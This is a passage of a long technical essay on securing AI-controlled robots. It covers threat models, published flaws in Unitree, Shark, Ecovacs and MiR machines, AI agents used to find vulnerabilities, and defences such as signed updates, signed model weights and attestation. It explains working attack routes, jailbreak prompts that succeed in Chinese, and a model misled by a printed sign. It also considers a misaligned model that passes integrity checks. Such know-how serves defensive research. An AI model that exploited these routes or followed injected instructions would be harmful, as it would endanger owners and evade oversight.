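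| The cart's own model | Inside the cart; can request any route or skill | Whatever a sign, a backdoor or faulty training has led it to pursue | Motion controller, safety monitor, hardware |

In 2020 researchers recorded several flaws that a stranger could exploit in transport robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). According to GCVE, a public catalogue of such flaws, the MiR100 and MiR200 ran their own Wi-Fi networks with widely known default passwords, which the maker had printed in its manuals. The control page also had a well-known default login, and according to the GCVE entry, "entry-level attackers" could take control. Anyone on the robot's network could also copy its indoor maps, according to another entry (GCVE, 2020). To guard against this attacker, the warehouse needs a different password for each cart, authenticated commands that an eavesdropper cannot replay, and encryption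 for the maps.

The shift manager passes all those checks because the account is real. Against this attacker, the company has to close accounts on the day people leave, limit each account to the areas and hours its holder works, and keep a log that the account holder cannot edit. A safety monitor would probably miss the theft because the cart drives slowly and safely to the wrong door.

These account rules don't affect the visitor with a lamp, so the cart also needs another kind of sensor that the lamp cannot fool, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, and a rule to slow down when the sensors disagree. If the cart's safety monitor relies on the same lidar as the navigation program, one false reading can cause errors in both.

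The cart needs protection from its own model, including checks on where the weights came from and whether anyone has changed them, and limits on speed and area that the model cannot alter. The model should have no access to passwords or the settings page. Integrity checks can catch a model that someone altered at a supplier. A misaligned model passes them because its weights are exactly the ones its developer released, so only the limits outside the model can protect against it.

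No single list of defenses would protect the warehouse from all four attackers, and few owners can afford every defense at once, so they have to judge which attackers they are likely to face.

### What recorded flaws suggest

The largest count of relevant flaws comes from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened on 2 December 2026. It covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. The group assessed 1,134 records with data up to 16 November, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Attackers could exploit 897 of them (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical contact with the hardware.

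A minority of those records, 255, are about robots as such. Of these, 167 (65%) describe flaws that could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share for robots could be higher. By the group's own assessment, 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it does not claim that anyone has carried out such attacks.

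Very few of the reported flaws require physical access, partly because researchers look for them less. A researcher can test a web page with a laptop, but testing a circuit board means buying the robot and taking it apart. Still, the robot figures give the warehouse owner good reason to worry about strangers attacking over the network before worrying about physical tampering.

The database has a commercial connection to VicOne, which sells protection for robots and gains if the danger looks large. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but the group's description on CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* page names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as organisers of its conference programme. VicOne's commercial interest is a reason to treat the safety judgements more cautiously than the counts, which outsiders can check against the published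 records.

A separate study tried to measure how much skill an attacker needs. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave an AI agent called CAI the product names of three consumer robots and had it look for weaknesses while a human operator guided and supervised it. The agent and operator found the 38 flaws that IOActive discusses: 9 in a Hookii robot lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner.

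The Hookii lawnmower had a maintenance service on the local network that gave root access without a password. On the robot, the agent found login details that every Hookii lawnmower shared. These gave access to the maker's message server, which still had its default administrator password. From there the team could see 267 connected lawnmowers and send commands to any of them. A separate login for each robot would have prevented one lawnmower's flaw from exposing the rest.

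The evidence is weaker for some of the physical dangers. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range, and its commands included motor control. However, the team found two of its twelve flaws by reading code alone and never confirmed a suspected fault that might reverse a motor setting. The 70-metre range for attacking the window cleaner comes from a radio module's data sheet, and nobody reports testing an attack at that distance. IOActive gives the same range for the exoskeleton, but the study does not support it.

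Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that the agent needed about 7 hours for all three robots, against an estimated 33 for human experts, but they warn that their times "do not represent controlled measurements". An outside human team that examined only the exoskeleton got similar results in about 5 hours, which does not look like months of specialised work. Most of the researchers behind the study work for Alias Robotics, which also makes CAI. These researchers argue that anyone could now do this, but they did not test the agent with a beginner in charge.

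Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 historical bugs when researchers gave them the code without hints. A robot maker can no longer count on attackers being unable to understand its software.

Many of the flaws take little understanding to exploit. In 2017 IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers such as SoftBank and Universal Robots and found nearly 50 flaws, among them network services without logins, unencrypted messages and unsigned updates. The three robots in the 2026 study had the same kinds of flaw, according to someone who worked on both studies. The two studies covered different products from different makers, so the comparison shows that the industry keeps making these mistakes, but not that any one company failed to improve. Makers responded poorly to the 2017 findings. Four of six replied, two promised repairs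 that never came, and one fixed a flaw more than a year later.

Counts of recorded flaws are also incomplete. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not request CVE numbers, the standard catalogue numbers for flaws, for any of their 38 findings because they doubt that the CVE system leads makers to repair anything. A database built only on those numbers would list no flaws for the three robots.

### What recorded attacks show

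*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use directly to gain access. Many recorded vulnerabilities go unused. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* lists 34 flaws published since 2020 in products from Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Working attack code is public for 22 of them, yet none appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. This is only weak reassurance, because a flaw can enter the catalogue only after somebody notices and reports an attack.

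Malicious attackers have taken over robots, however. In May 2024 a stranger took control of an Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum in a Minnesota home and shouted racial slurs at the family through its speaker. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, drawing on reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes two more cases within days. One vacuum chased a dog around a house in Los Angeles, and another shouted slurs in El Paso until its owners unplugged it. The attackers used the live camera and remote-control feature that Ecovacs had built for owners.

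How the attackers got in is less certain. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). In this technique, criminals try passwords stolen from other websites in case people have reused them. But Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024) reports that the trouble continued after one owner reset his password and restarted the robot. That does not rule out the company's explanation, since an intruder who is already logged in can sometimes stay logged in after a password change. PC Gamer notes that researchers had warned Ecovacs in December 2023 about other flaws. ABC later took over a vacuum over Bluetooth from more than 100 metres away, but it did so as a test with the owner's consent, so this is evidence of a flaw rather than a case of criminal attack.

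If Ecovacs is right, these attackers resemble the dismissed shift manager more than the visitor with a lamp, because they got in through accounts and used ordinary features. Sensor attacks and planted backdoors have worked in experiments, but the Ecovacs takeovers needed neither. Account security is therefore the best-supported place for the warehouse to start.

The known cases probably give a distorted picture of attackers' aims, because the vacuums' owners noticed only when an intruder shouted at them. The Minnesota owner worried that a quiet intruder could have watched his children near the bathroom. Such an intruder may have used the Hookii server, where one outside computer stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not identify the computer, which could as easily have belonged to a business partner as to a spy.

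### A humanoid that spies or attacks

A humanoid robot carries cameras and microphones through rooms that a company might never let a visitor enter, and it often has its own network connection. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined how a spy could use a Unitree G1. During a ten-minute recording, the robot sent a report to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The reports covered its battery, orientation, running services, and the torque and temperature of each joint.

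The study did not confirm that the robot sent sound or pictures to those servers. The reports were under 5 kilobytes each, far too small to contain video or to account for the traffic of about a megabit per second measured on one connection. The study does not say what the rest of that traffic was. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* goes further than this evidence when it describes the G1 as "quietly transmitting audio, video, and sensor data".

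A spy on the same local network as the G1 could collect data from its microphones, camera and lidar without access to the maker's servers, because the robot publishes that data unencrypted on its internal message channels. Encrypting those channels would prevent this, but it would not stop the maker's own software from sending data. An owner who distrusts the maker has to control the robot's outgoing connections.

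Recorded Future, which sells information about such threats, rates stolen trade secrets, halted production and financial fraud as high risks for companies that use humanoids. Fraudsters would use the robot mainly to get into the office network. The company also considers a major physical incident involving an AI-controlled machine "almost certain" within a decade, and treats the Ecovacs takeovers as an early sign. The forecast is broader than it sounds, because a long factory shutdown or a well-publicised case of spying would count, as would an injury.

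Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre also tried to attack Unitree's cloud from the G1 humanoid by installing CAI on the robot's computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers, looked for weaknesses and tried to log in. The server refused anonymous access. The agent had also prepared logins that used the robot's certificates, but the team did not try them for ethical reasons, so it is unknown whether the server would have accepted them.

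## How a machine decides whom to obey and which software to run

Unitree's server refused an anonymous login from the G1 humanoid, so it evidently checked who was connecting. A login with the robot's own certificate would have raised a separate question about what one genuine robot may do on that server. Engineers have to answer four questions for any AI-controlled machine: who is communicating with it, what that person or program may do, who owns the machine, and whether its software is genuine.

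Checking that a credential is genuine doesn't establish what its holder may do, who owns the machine, or whether its software has been tampered with. A genuine hotel key card, for example, opens only one room. It doesn't make the guest the room's owner or let them decide who else gets a card, and the fact that it works doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the lock. Robot makers often merge these questions, for example by treating anyone who can complete the Bluetooth setup as the owner.

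### A sound first setup

A new robot has no record of its owner, so the first setup has to create one while strangers may be listening. Matter, a smart-home standard with the backing of Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, has a careful procedure for this. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, set out the whole sequence, and there is more detail in Google's *Attestation*, a guide for developers. A robot dog could use the same procedure with two additions, a button on its body and a signed record of ownership:

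1. In the factory, a security chip in the robot generates a private key *d*, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key *D*. The maker signs a certificate that links *D* to the robot's serial number. No other robot has the same *d*.
2. At home, the owner presses the button, which opens setup for a few minutes, and scans a code printed under the battery. The app and the robot use the code to agree on a session key *K* without ever sending the code itself.
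3. The app sends the robot a fresh random number *n*, which in Matter is 32 bytes long.
4. The robot replies with the signature Sign(*d*, *n* ∥ *c* ∥ *info*). The symbol ∥ joins pieces of data, *c* is a value that both sides derive from the current session, and *info* describes the product. The app checks the signature with *D*, and checks the certificate for *D* with the maker's public key.
5. The app gives the robot a list of who may do what. Matter has four levels: viewing readings, giving commands, changing settings and full administration. Every command then carries a counter *i* and the code MAC(*K*, *i* ∥ *command*), and the robot rejects any counter it has already seen. Later sessions get new keys.
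6. The maker's cloud sends a random number of its own, and the robot signs it together with the name of the owner's account. The cloud records an owner only after checking that signature.

The random number prevents replay, because a recorded reply contains an old number. The session value *c* stops an impostor from passing the challenge to a genuine robot elsewhere and returning its answer. The button and the code show that the person is beside the robot, whereas a Bluetooth signal could come from the street.

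Each robot needs its own private key because some keys will leak. Nino and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recovered protected keys from 13 devices, all in under 24 hours. A thief who recovers a robot's unique key can impersonate only that robot.

In Matter, the hub checks that a new device is genuine, but the device does not check the hub, so anybody's computer can act as one. In a simulated smart home, Nino and colleagues showed that a visitor with brief physical access could copy credentials and leave behind a hidden device that watched and controlled the others. If a robot already has an owner, the cloud should therefore require that owner's consent, as well as the button and the code, before accepting a new one. Otherwise a houseguest could take the robot over. If the owner dies or sells the robot without releasing it, the maker needs a slower manual process, such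 as checking a receipt.

### What the Go2 left out

The audit of the Unitree Go2 by Huang and colleagues, most of them at Shandong University, shows what happens without these steps. The team recorded the robot's Bluetooth traffic during setup, took the phone app apart, intercepted its messages to the cloud, and replayed and altered requests. They also scanned the robot's network services, tried prompts in two languages and connected to its USB port. They found ten flaws:

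| Flaw in the Go2 | What it concerns | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot and every copy of the app contains the same setup key | Who is speaking | Anyone with the key can pose as the owner's app |
| The app proves itself with a fixed greeting | Who is speaking | A recorded greeting works again on any Go2 |
| The same key protects the home Wi-Fi password | Secrecy | A nearby listener can recover the password |
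| The app accepts any server's certificate | Who is speaking | Someone on the network can pose as Unitree's cloud |
| The robot has a default password for remote login | Who is speaking | Anyone on the same network can take over the computer |
| The voice model's refusals depend on the language | Safety training | Prompts that fail in English work in Chinese |
| A relay inside the phone app accepts requests from other apps | Who is speaking | A malicious app on the phone can move the robot |
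| The cloud gives an unclaimed robot to the first account that asks | Who owns the machine | A stranger can claim it before the buyer does |
| The cloud can remove an owner without proof from the robot | Who owns the machine | The owner loses the robot's account |
| The USB port gives open access to the robot's storage | Whether software is genuine | Anyone at the port can copy or replace all of it |

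Only one of the ten concerns the model, and there the team showed insults and role-play in Chinese, not a dangerous movement.

The setup has no unique secret, no random challenge and no reply that only one robot or one app could produce. Encrypting the greeting does not help, because the key and the greeting never change. The encrypted version is therefore always the same, and an attacker could replay it without knowing what it means.

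The ownership flaws follow from this. The cloud assumes that whoever completes the Bluetooth setup has the robot in front of them, but a stranger with the shared key and the serial number can complete it too. An attacker who combined the two flaws could remove the rightful owner, claim the robot, and repeat this whenever the owner got it back. Huang and colleagues derive these takeovers from how the cloud service works and give no count of successful attempts.

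They also argue that the Go2's weaknesses reflect problems across legged and humanoid robots, but an audit of a single product cannot establish that. Other makers have done better in at least one respect. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compared commercial robots using public documents and found that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own keys, while Unitree has had credentials that worked across its fleet.

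### UniPwn

The audit presents all ten flaws as previously undocumented, but Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had already disclosed the shared key and the fixed greeting in September 2025, as part of an attack they called UniPwn. The attack affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could use the key and greeting to pass as an authenticated user and then gain root access. The official record of the greeting flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-60251* (2025), shows that the robots accepted any greeting that contained one particular word, not only the fixed one.

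Getting from the greeting to root access required a second mistake, a failure of authorization. The robot's software ran any system commands contained in the Wi-Fi name or password, and it ran them with full privileges. A houseguest whom the owner allowed to change only the Wi-Fi settings would be correctly authenticated and could still take over the whole computer. Unique keys would have kept strangers out, but Unitree also had to make the software treat the Wi-Fi name and password as plain text.

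INCIBE's record gives the greeting flaw a severity of 5 out of 10, or "medium". That may be fair for the flaw alone, but anyone using the score to decide what to repair would miss that the flaw was the first step in a complete takeover. The humanoids and the dogs had the same flaws because they share firmware, as the US vulnerability catalogue NVD records.

Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help. The shared key makes this possible because an infected robot already holds a credential that all nearby Unitree robots accept. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so their warning about spread was a sound deduction from the design rather than an observation.

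Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who examined the G1 humanoid with Makris and Finisterre, report that a second key that is the same across the fleet encrypts its configuration files. They nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot and say it has no hard-coded secrets. Their own findings contradict the second claim. The first could still be true, but that would mean the other commercial robots they have seen have even less mature security.

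Giving each robot its own key does not help if the cloud gives that key to people who don't own the robot. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Unitree's cloud gave robots' keys to any logged-in customer until the company added an ownership check in the summer of 2026.

### A genuine certificate with too much power

Unlike the Go2, each Shark vacuum had a certificate that its cloud service, on Amazon Web Services (AWS), checked properly. The only fault was in the permissions that came with the certificate.

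Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to private inboxes. The cloud keeps an inbox for each vacuum, where the owner's app leaves commands and the vacuum collects them. Write *R*(*i*) for the set of inboxes that vacuum *i*'s certificate can use. The safe rule is

*R*(*i*) = {*i*}

so that a stolen certificate exposes one vacuum. In SharkNinja's rules, *R*(*i*) contained every Shark device in the same AWS region, meaning the same geographical group of data centres. Amazon warns its customers about this mistake. In AWS's *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive*, a guide to an automated check, the company advises that a device's policy should cover that device and no or very few others, and rates violations as critical.

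The researcher, who publishes as tokay0, had to take apart only one vacuum. He then ran commands as root on his other vacuum, a different model, through the cloud and watched its camera feed. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that in 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and that 673,816 of those devices responded to a harmless probe in a way that suggested they would accept such commands. He did not try to control any of them, so the second figure estimates how many vacuums were exposed.

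Stronger authentication would not have helped here, because every malicious command would have come with a genuine certificate. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a tester at the security company Finite State, who called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Cancelling the stolen certificate would have stopped an attacker only until he bought another vacuum. SharkNinja had to narrow the rule for all its vacuums, which it could do in its own cloud account without changing the vacuums themselves.

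SharkNinja's repair still took from 1 March, when tokay0 reported the flaw, to 20 July, a week after he published it. In early 2026, DJI repaired a similar fault, which had exposed about 6,700 Romo vacuums, within weeks. Because SharkNinja made its repair in the cloud, the vacuums themselves still accept the same commands as before. Anyone who gained control of the company's cloud account could presumably still command them all.

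### Proving that software is genuine

An update can replace every check described so far, so a robot has to check software at least as strictly as commands. With signed updates, the robot installs a release only after verifying the maker's signature.

Unitree's update files had encryption and a checksum instead, according to the security research group AHA!'s advisory *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Encryption hides a file's contents and a checksum reveals a damaged download, but neither proves who made the file. The software in the robots contained everything needed to work out the encryption key, so anyone who studied it could produce an update that a robot would accept as Unitree's. AHA! knew of no public method for getting such a file onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. An attacker would first need another way to gain access, but could then install software that survived for years.

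Signatures don't expire, so an attacker can install a genuine old release to bring back a flaw that the maker has since fixed. To prevent this, the robot stores a minimum version number and rejects anything older, a measure that Huang and colleagues recommend for the Go2.

Checking updates as they arrive does not stop someone who writes directly to the storage, as the Go2's USB port allows. Secure boot guards against this by checking the software each time the machine starts. A small program that the attacker cannot change verifies the signature of the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after, and so on up to the software that moves the legs. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes such a chain in the Spot robot dog. If any check fails, Spot will not operate. Changes that an intruder makes only in memory disappear at the next restart. A security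 chip also keeps the key to Spot's encrypted disk and releases it only if the startup firmware and its settings are unaltered. These details about Spot are the company's own account, not the result of an outside test.

### Checking the model's weights

A system that verifies programs may not check the model, because weights are data. If an intruder replaced the model, the robot would start normally, with every program intact, but the intruder's model would make its decisions.

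The remedy is to sign the weights too, but a model can take up many gigabytes, and reading all of it at every start is slow. A hash tree avoids this. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same one. The maker cuts the file into blocks, computes the hash of each block, then the hash of each pair of hashes, and continues until one remains:

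*h*₁₂ = H(H(*b*₁) ∥ H(*b*₂))

The maker signs only this last hash, the root. When the robot reads a block, it recomputes the hashes on the path from that block to the root. An 8-gigabyte model split into 4-kilobyte blocks has about two million blocks (roughly 2²¹), so each path has only 21 steps. Spot's software uses a signed hash tree for the read-only part of its disk, and a maker could store a model's weights there too.

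The signature shows that the maker released those weights, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that someone planted before the release. It also doesn't cover data created after the sale, such as a robot's map of the house, its saved notes and any skills it learns at home. The robot can protect this data with its own key, which lets it detect edits someone makes after removing the disk. However, a hijacked program with permission to write notes can still write false ones.

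### Proof to someone who is not there

Suppose a warehouse's fleet server has to know whether cart 12 is running the latest release before it gives the cart a job. It can't rely on the version number that the cart reports, since malware could report the same number. Remote attestation has a chip in the cart provide evidence that the malware cannot forge. As the cart starts, each program is measured before it runs, and the chip adds the measurement to a running hash:

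*r*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*r*ⱼ ∥ H(*program*ⱼ))

No software can set this value back without a restart. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the final *r*, and the server compares *r* with the value for the correct release.

Matter includes an optional check in which the device sends hashes of its firmware and the hub compares them with a public register. Google restricts this to devices whose secure boot system handles the signing key. Otherwise, malware could use the key to sign false hashes.

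The evidence describes the machine at startup. If an intruder takes over a running program an hour later, *r* stays the same, so it is safer for the server to restart a suspicious cart before asking it for evidence. The chip may also have flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found a flaw, now patched, in Caliptra, an open-source design for chips of this kind.

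### Debug ports and the maker's own access

The Shark certificate was extracted through a debug console, and the G1 also has exposed debug connectors. Manufacturers need these ports in the factory, and repair staff need them later. A port is safer if it stays locked until it receives a signed, short-lived permit for that specific robot.

Boston Dynamics applies much the same idea to remote repairs. Its staff can log in to a customer's Spot only during a support case, with notice and consent, using a short-lived credential that works only on that robot. A protected key store issues the credential and logs which employee received it, and the customer can block the connection altogether. Unitree's older Go1 lacked such controls. Anyone who found its remote-access service on the web could see where the robots were and watch live video without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics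 manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Anyone who also had the default password could drive the robot.

### Cost, repair, lost keys and life offline

Cost is a weak excuse for a shared key. Matter products, which were in millions of homes by November 2024, include lamps and smart plugs, and each device must have its own certificate. The maker of a humanoid that sells for around $20,000 can afford one for each robot. Supporting the robots afterwards costs more, because for as long as they are in use the maker has to guard the signing keys, issue updates and employ people to respond when researchers report flaws.

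A more serious objection is that restricting a robot to its maker's software hinders repair and research. Such a robot depends on its maker for fixes, and makers have confirmed fixes for only about half of the recorded robot flaws. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum about Unitree's machines. Huang's team and tokay0 both used open hardware ports to find flaws that put other customers at risk. Locking those ports would not have removed the flaws, and perhaps only criminals would have made the effort to find them.

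A maker can meet much of this objection by letting owners unlock their own robots. Unlocking should require physical access and erase the stored keys and personal data, and the robot should then show at every start that it runs unofficial software. The maker's cloud service can treat it as an unknown device from then on. The owner can study or repair the robot, and a thief who unlocks a stolen one learns nothing about the previous household. Boston Dynamics offers a narrower option. Customers can add their own programs to the Site Hub, the server that manages a group of Spot robots, and the company's signature check does not cover those programs. Police forces and factories may reasonably want robots that nobody can unlock.

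Signing software also requires the maker to protect a key. If the maker loses the key, its robots will never accept another update, and anyone who copies it can sign malware for every robot. Requiring signatures from any two of three keys guards against both, because the maker can lose one key and still issue updates, and a thief with only one key can't get malware accepted. The three keys should be kept in different places.

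The signature method may also have to change during a robot's life. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said leading AI companies had told it of discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. A maker who burns a single method permanently into the hardware cannot change it without replacing parts.

None of this requires a permanent internet connection. A Spot administrator loads each release directly onto the robot and chooses when to install it, and the robot can verify the signature offline. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that can also run fully offline, although the company does not recommend this. Each unit has a different random password.

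Credentials are harder to cancel offline, because a disconnected robot cannot receive notice that one has been stolen. The usual solution is to make credentials expire. A cart that returns to its dock can get a new one from the warehouse's own server each night, so a stolen credential works for at most 24 hours. An inspection robot that spends a month in a mine needs credentials that last a month, and its owner has to accept that a stolen one could work for that long.

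### Revoking keys and recovering a fleet

Revoking a key means making every machine that relies on it stop accepting it. If each robot has its own certificate, the cloud can block one robot by adding its certificate's serial number to a revocation list, without affecting the others. Revoking an authority that signs certificates is far more disruptive. In Matter, a manufacturer may use one such authority for a single product or for its whole range. Once a hub receives notice that the authority has been revoked, it will reject every device whose certificate that authority signed, including devices that were never compromised, so a manufacturer with several product lines is better off with several authorities.

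Nobody can revoke a shared key this way, because all the genuine robots use it. To retire a key like the one in UniPwn, a maker has to change the software in the robots and in the phone app. Robots that miss the update keep accepting the old key. Updated robots have to refuse the old method completely, or an attacker will request it.

Suppose malware has spread over Bluetooth to some of a warehouse's 40 robots, and nobody knows which. The operator should first bring all 40 to a safe stop, switch off their Bluetooth and disconnect them from the network. Otherwise, a clean robot could catch the malware again from an infected one nearby before it received the fix.

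The operator must next reinstall the software but cannot trust the running system to do it. Makris warned that malware on a Unitree robot could disable new firmware installations without the user knowing. The robot therefore needs a small recovery program in memory that no software can alter. A technician starts it with a button, and it accepts only signed releases. A technician could also use the Go2's open USB port for this kind of recovery, but an attacker could use it just as easily.

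The operator should replace the keys only after the clean installation, since malware that was still running could copy the new ones too. Keys in ordinary storage need to be replaced, along with the Wi-Fi and account passwords. A private key inside a security chip is safer, because the malware could use it but probably not copy it. The fleet server should then require attestation before it readmits each robot.

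Spot restores its last working release when something interrupts an update. A robot with rollback protection should raise its minimum version number only after the new release has started successfully. If it raises the minimum earlier and the new release fails, the robot will refuse to return to the old one and will have nothing it can run.

At 20 minutes per robot, one technician could remove the infection from all the warehouse's robots in about 13 hours. A maker with half a million vacuums in people's homes cannot send technicians to fix them. Its cloud can instead refuse all commands to any vacuum that fails attestation and allow only the traffic needed for an update. Some owners will never press the recovery button, so their vacuums will stay cut off from the cloud but may still be infected and connected to the home Wi-Fi.

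## Commands that reach the motors without passing the model

Many machines check every phone, account and update that contacts them from outside but act on any message that appears on their internal network. If a stranger's program joins such a network inside a walking robot and publishes a walking speed, the motion controller handles it exactly as it would a speed from the navigation program. The robot starts walking, and its model never receives a request it could refuse.

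### Why the inside of a machine trusts itself

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as networks of networks, in which data must travel from sensors through computers to actuators and back on a predictable schedule. For decades engineers designed such networks for speed, low cost and easy repair. Checking who sent each message seemed to add little protection, because the wires ran inside a closed case and anyone who could open it could also cut a brake line.

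ROS 2 is just as open by default. A new program announces itself on the network, finds the available topics and can publish to any of them. Developers like this because they can attach a recording tool or replace a planner without changing the rest of the robot. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, notes that messages are also unencrypted unless the owner turns security on. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, points out that several programs can publish to the same topic and a subscriber cannot tell which of them sent a given message.

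Cars and many robot arms use the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which Bosch introduced in 1986. A CAN message, or frame, begins with an identifier that indicates what the data is about, such as wheel speed. The identifier also determines which frame goes first when two controllers transmit at once. The frame has no field for the sender. It ends with a checksum for detecting errors caused by electrical noise, but a forger can easily compute a correct one.

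Drones often use MAVLink, a compact protocol for radio links between an aircraft and its ground station. Its messages carry a sender number, but the sender fills it in and nothing verifies it. Modbus dates from 1979 and still controls pumps, conveyors and valves in factories. Its messages name a device and the action it should take, and any computer that can connect can send them.

| Network | What a message states | Proof of sender as standard | Optional protection |
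|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 over DDS | Topic | None | SROS 2 |
| CAN | Kind of data and its priority | None | Authentication codes inside the frame |
| MAVLink | Claimed sender number | None | Signing, in version 2 |
| Modbus | Device addressed and action | None | Encrypted version with certificates, from 2018 |

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on robots that run on large general-purpose models. It concludes that these robots inherit the insecure communication channels of older robots and add new risks.

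### Bridges and confused deputies

Connecting a robot's closed network to a radio gives outsiders a way in. The owner's phone app uses WebRTC and the motion controller uses DDS, so for the app's joystick to work, the maker adds a bridge, a program that copies messages from one network to the other. If the bridge accepts connections without a login, everyone in Wi-Fi range gets the access that the designers meant for the robot's own programs.

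Even a bridge that forwards very little can be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to misuse the permissions of the programs behind it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that could write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to save their debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to change.

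Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The compiler used its own rights for a request that should have depended on the user's, though it had no bug in the ordinary sense and nobody had stolen its permissions. A robot contains many possible deputies, since the programs that save files, install skills or pass on commands usually have more authority than the people who send them requests. A model with access to tools can also be a confused deputy, for example when it uses the authority its owner gave it to follow a stranger's printed sign.

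### The Go2's program manager

Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, bought a Unitree Go2 robot dog and found a serious flaw two days after it arrived. Go2 owners can build small programs from ready-made blocks in the phone app and start them with a button on the handheld controller. A program manager on the robot saves and runs these programs.

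The manager received its programs over DDS and did not check who sent them. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, the official US record, anyone on the same network could send a program and assign it to a controller button. The program ran with root access when someone pressed the button, and the assignment survived restarts. The owner could therefore trigger the attack unknowingly, perhaps weeks after the intruder had left. The record lists a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

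This design had two faults. The manager accepted tasks from unknown senders, and it ran them with root access, which a dance routine or a patrol doesn't need. Fixing only the first fault can leave the second exploitable by another route. On consumer robots, firmware version 1.1.11 hid the message channels that the original attack used, which blocked that attack. The same day they learned this, the researchers reached the same manager by altering the action blocks that the phone app stored in its database. The second attack is harder because someone must first change data on the phone, but it also gives root access.

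Unitree reproduced both attacks in November 2025 and told Laflamme that version 1.1.13, released in February 2026, contained patches. It also tightened its review of the programs that customers share in its online marketplace. The unauthenticated DDS channel will probably remain in the EDU version, though, because of what Unitree calls the product's requirements. Universities presumably buy this version to send the robot their own commands. That is a fair reason to leave the middleware open, but it means the robot's safety depends partly on the laboratory's Wi-Fi password.

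### UniBLEed: two ways into a humanoid

Laflamme then spent about three months on Unitree's G1 humanoid. In August 2026 he published UniBLEed, which describes two separate routes to root access on the G1 EDU.

The first route starts at a bridge from WebRTC to DDS that required no authentication. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* lists this weakness along with a fixed encryption key that any program on the robot could read and an upload function in the robot's chatbot that did not restrict where it saved a file. The function let owners give the chatbot documents to draw on. As Paganini explains, an attacker could use it to put a file in another service's folder, and that service ran scripts as root without checking the files it found there.

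Hardy's compiler had nearly the same flaw, since it also let the requester choose the file. The G1 had two deputies in a row. The chatbot's upload function let a stranger write files to places they could not otherwise write to, and the script service then ran files the stranger had no permission to run. The attack went through the chatbot's software but did not require the language model to respond, so safety training did not help. The chatbot service should have been able to write only in its own folder, and the script service should have run only files signed by the manufacturer.

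The second route starts over Bluetooth and requires no pairing. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. The cloud released robots' keys to any logged-in customer, so it too was a confused deputy. With the key, an attacker could use both the Bluetooth setup functions and the WebRTC link. A memory error in the Bluetooth software then gave the attacker root access to the computer that controls the legs.

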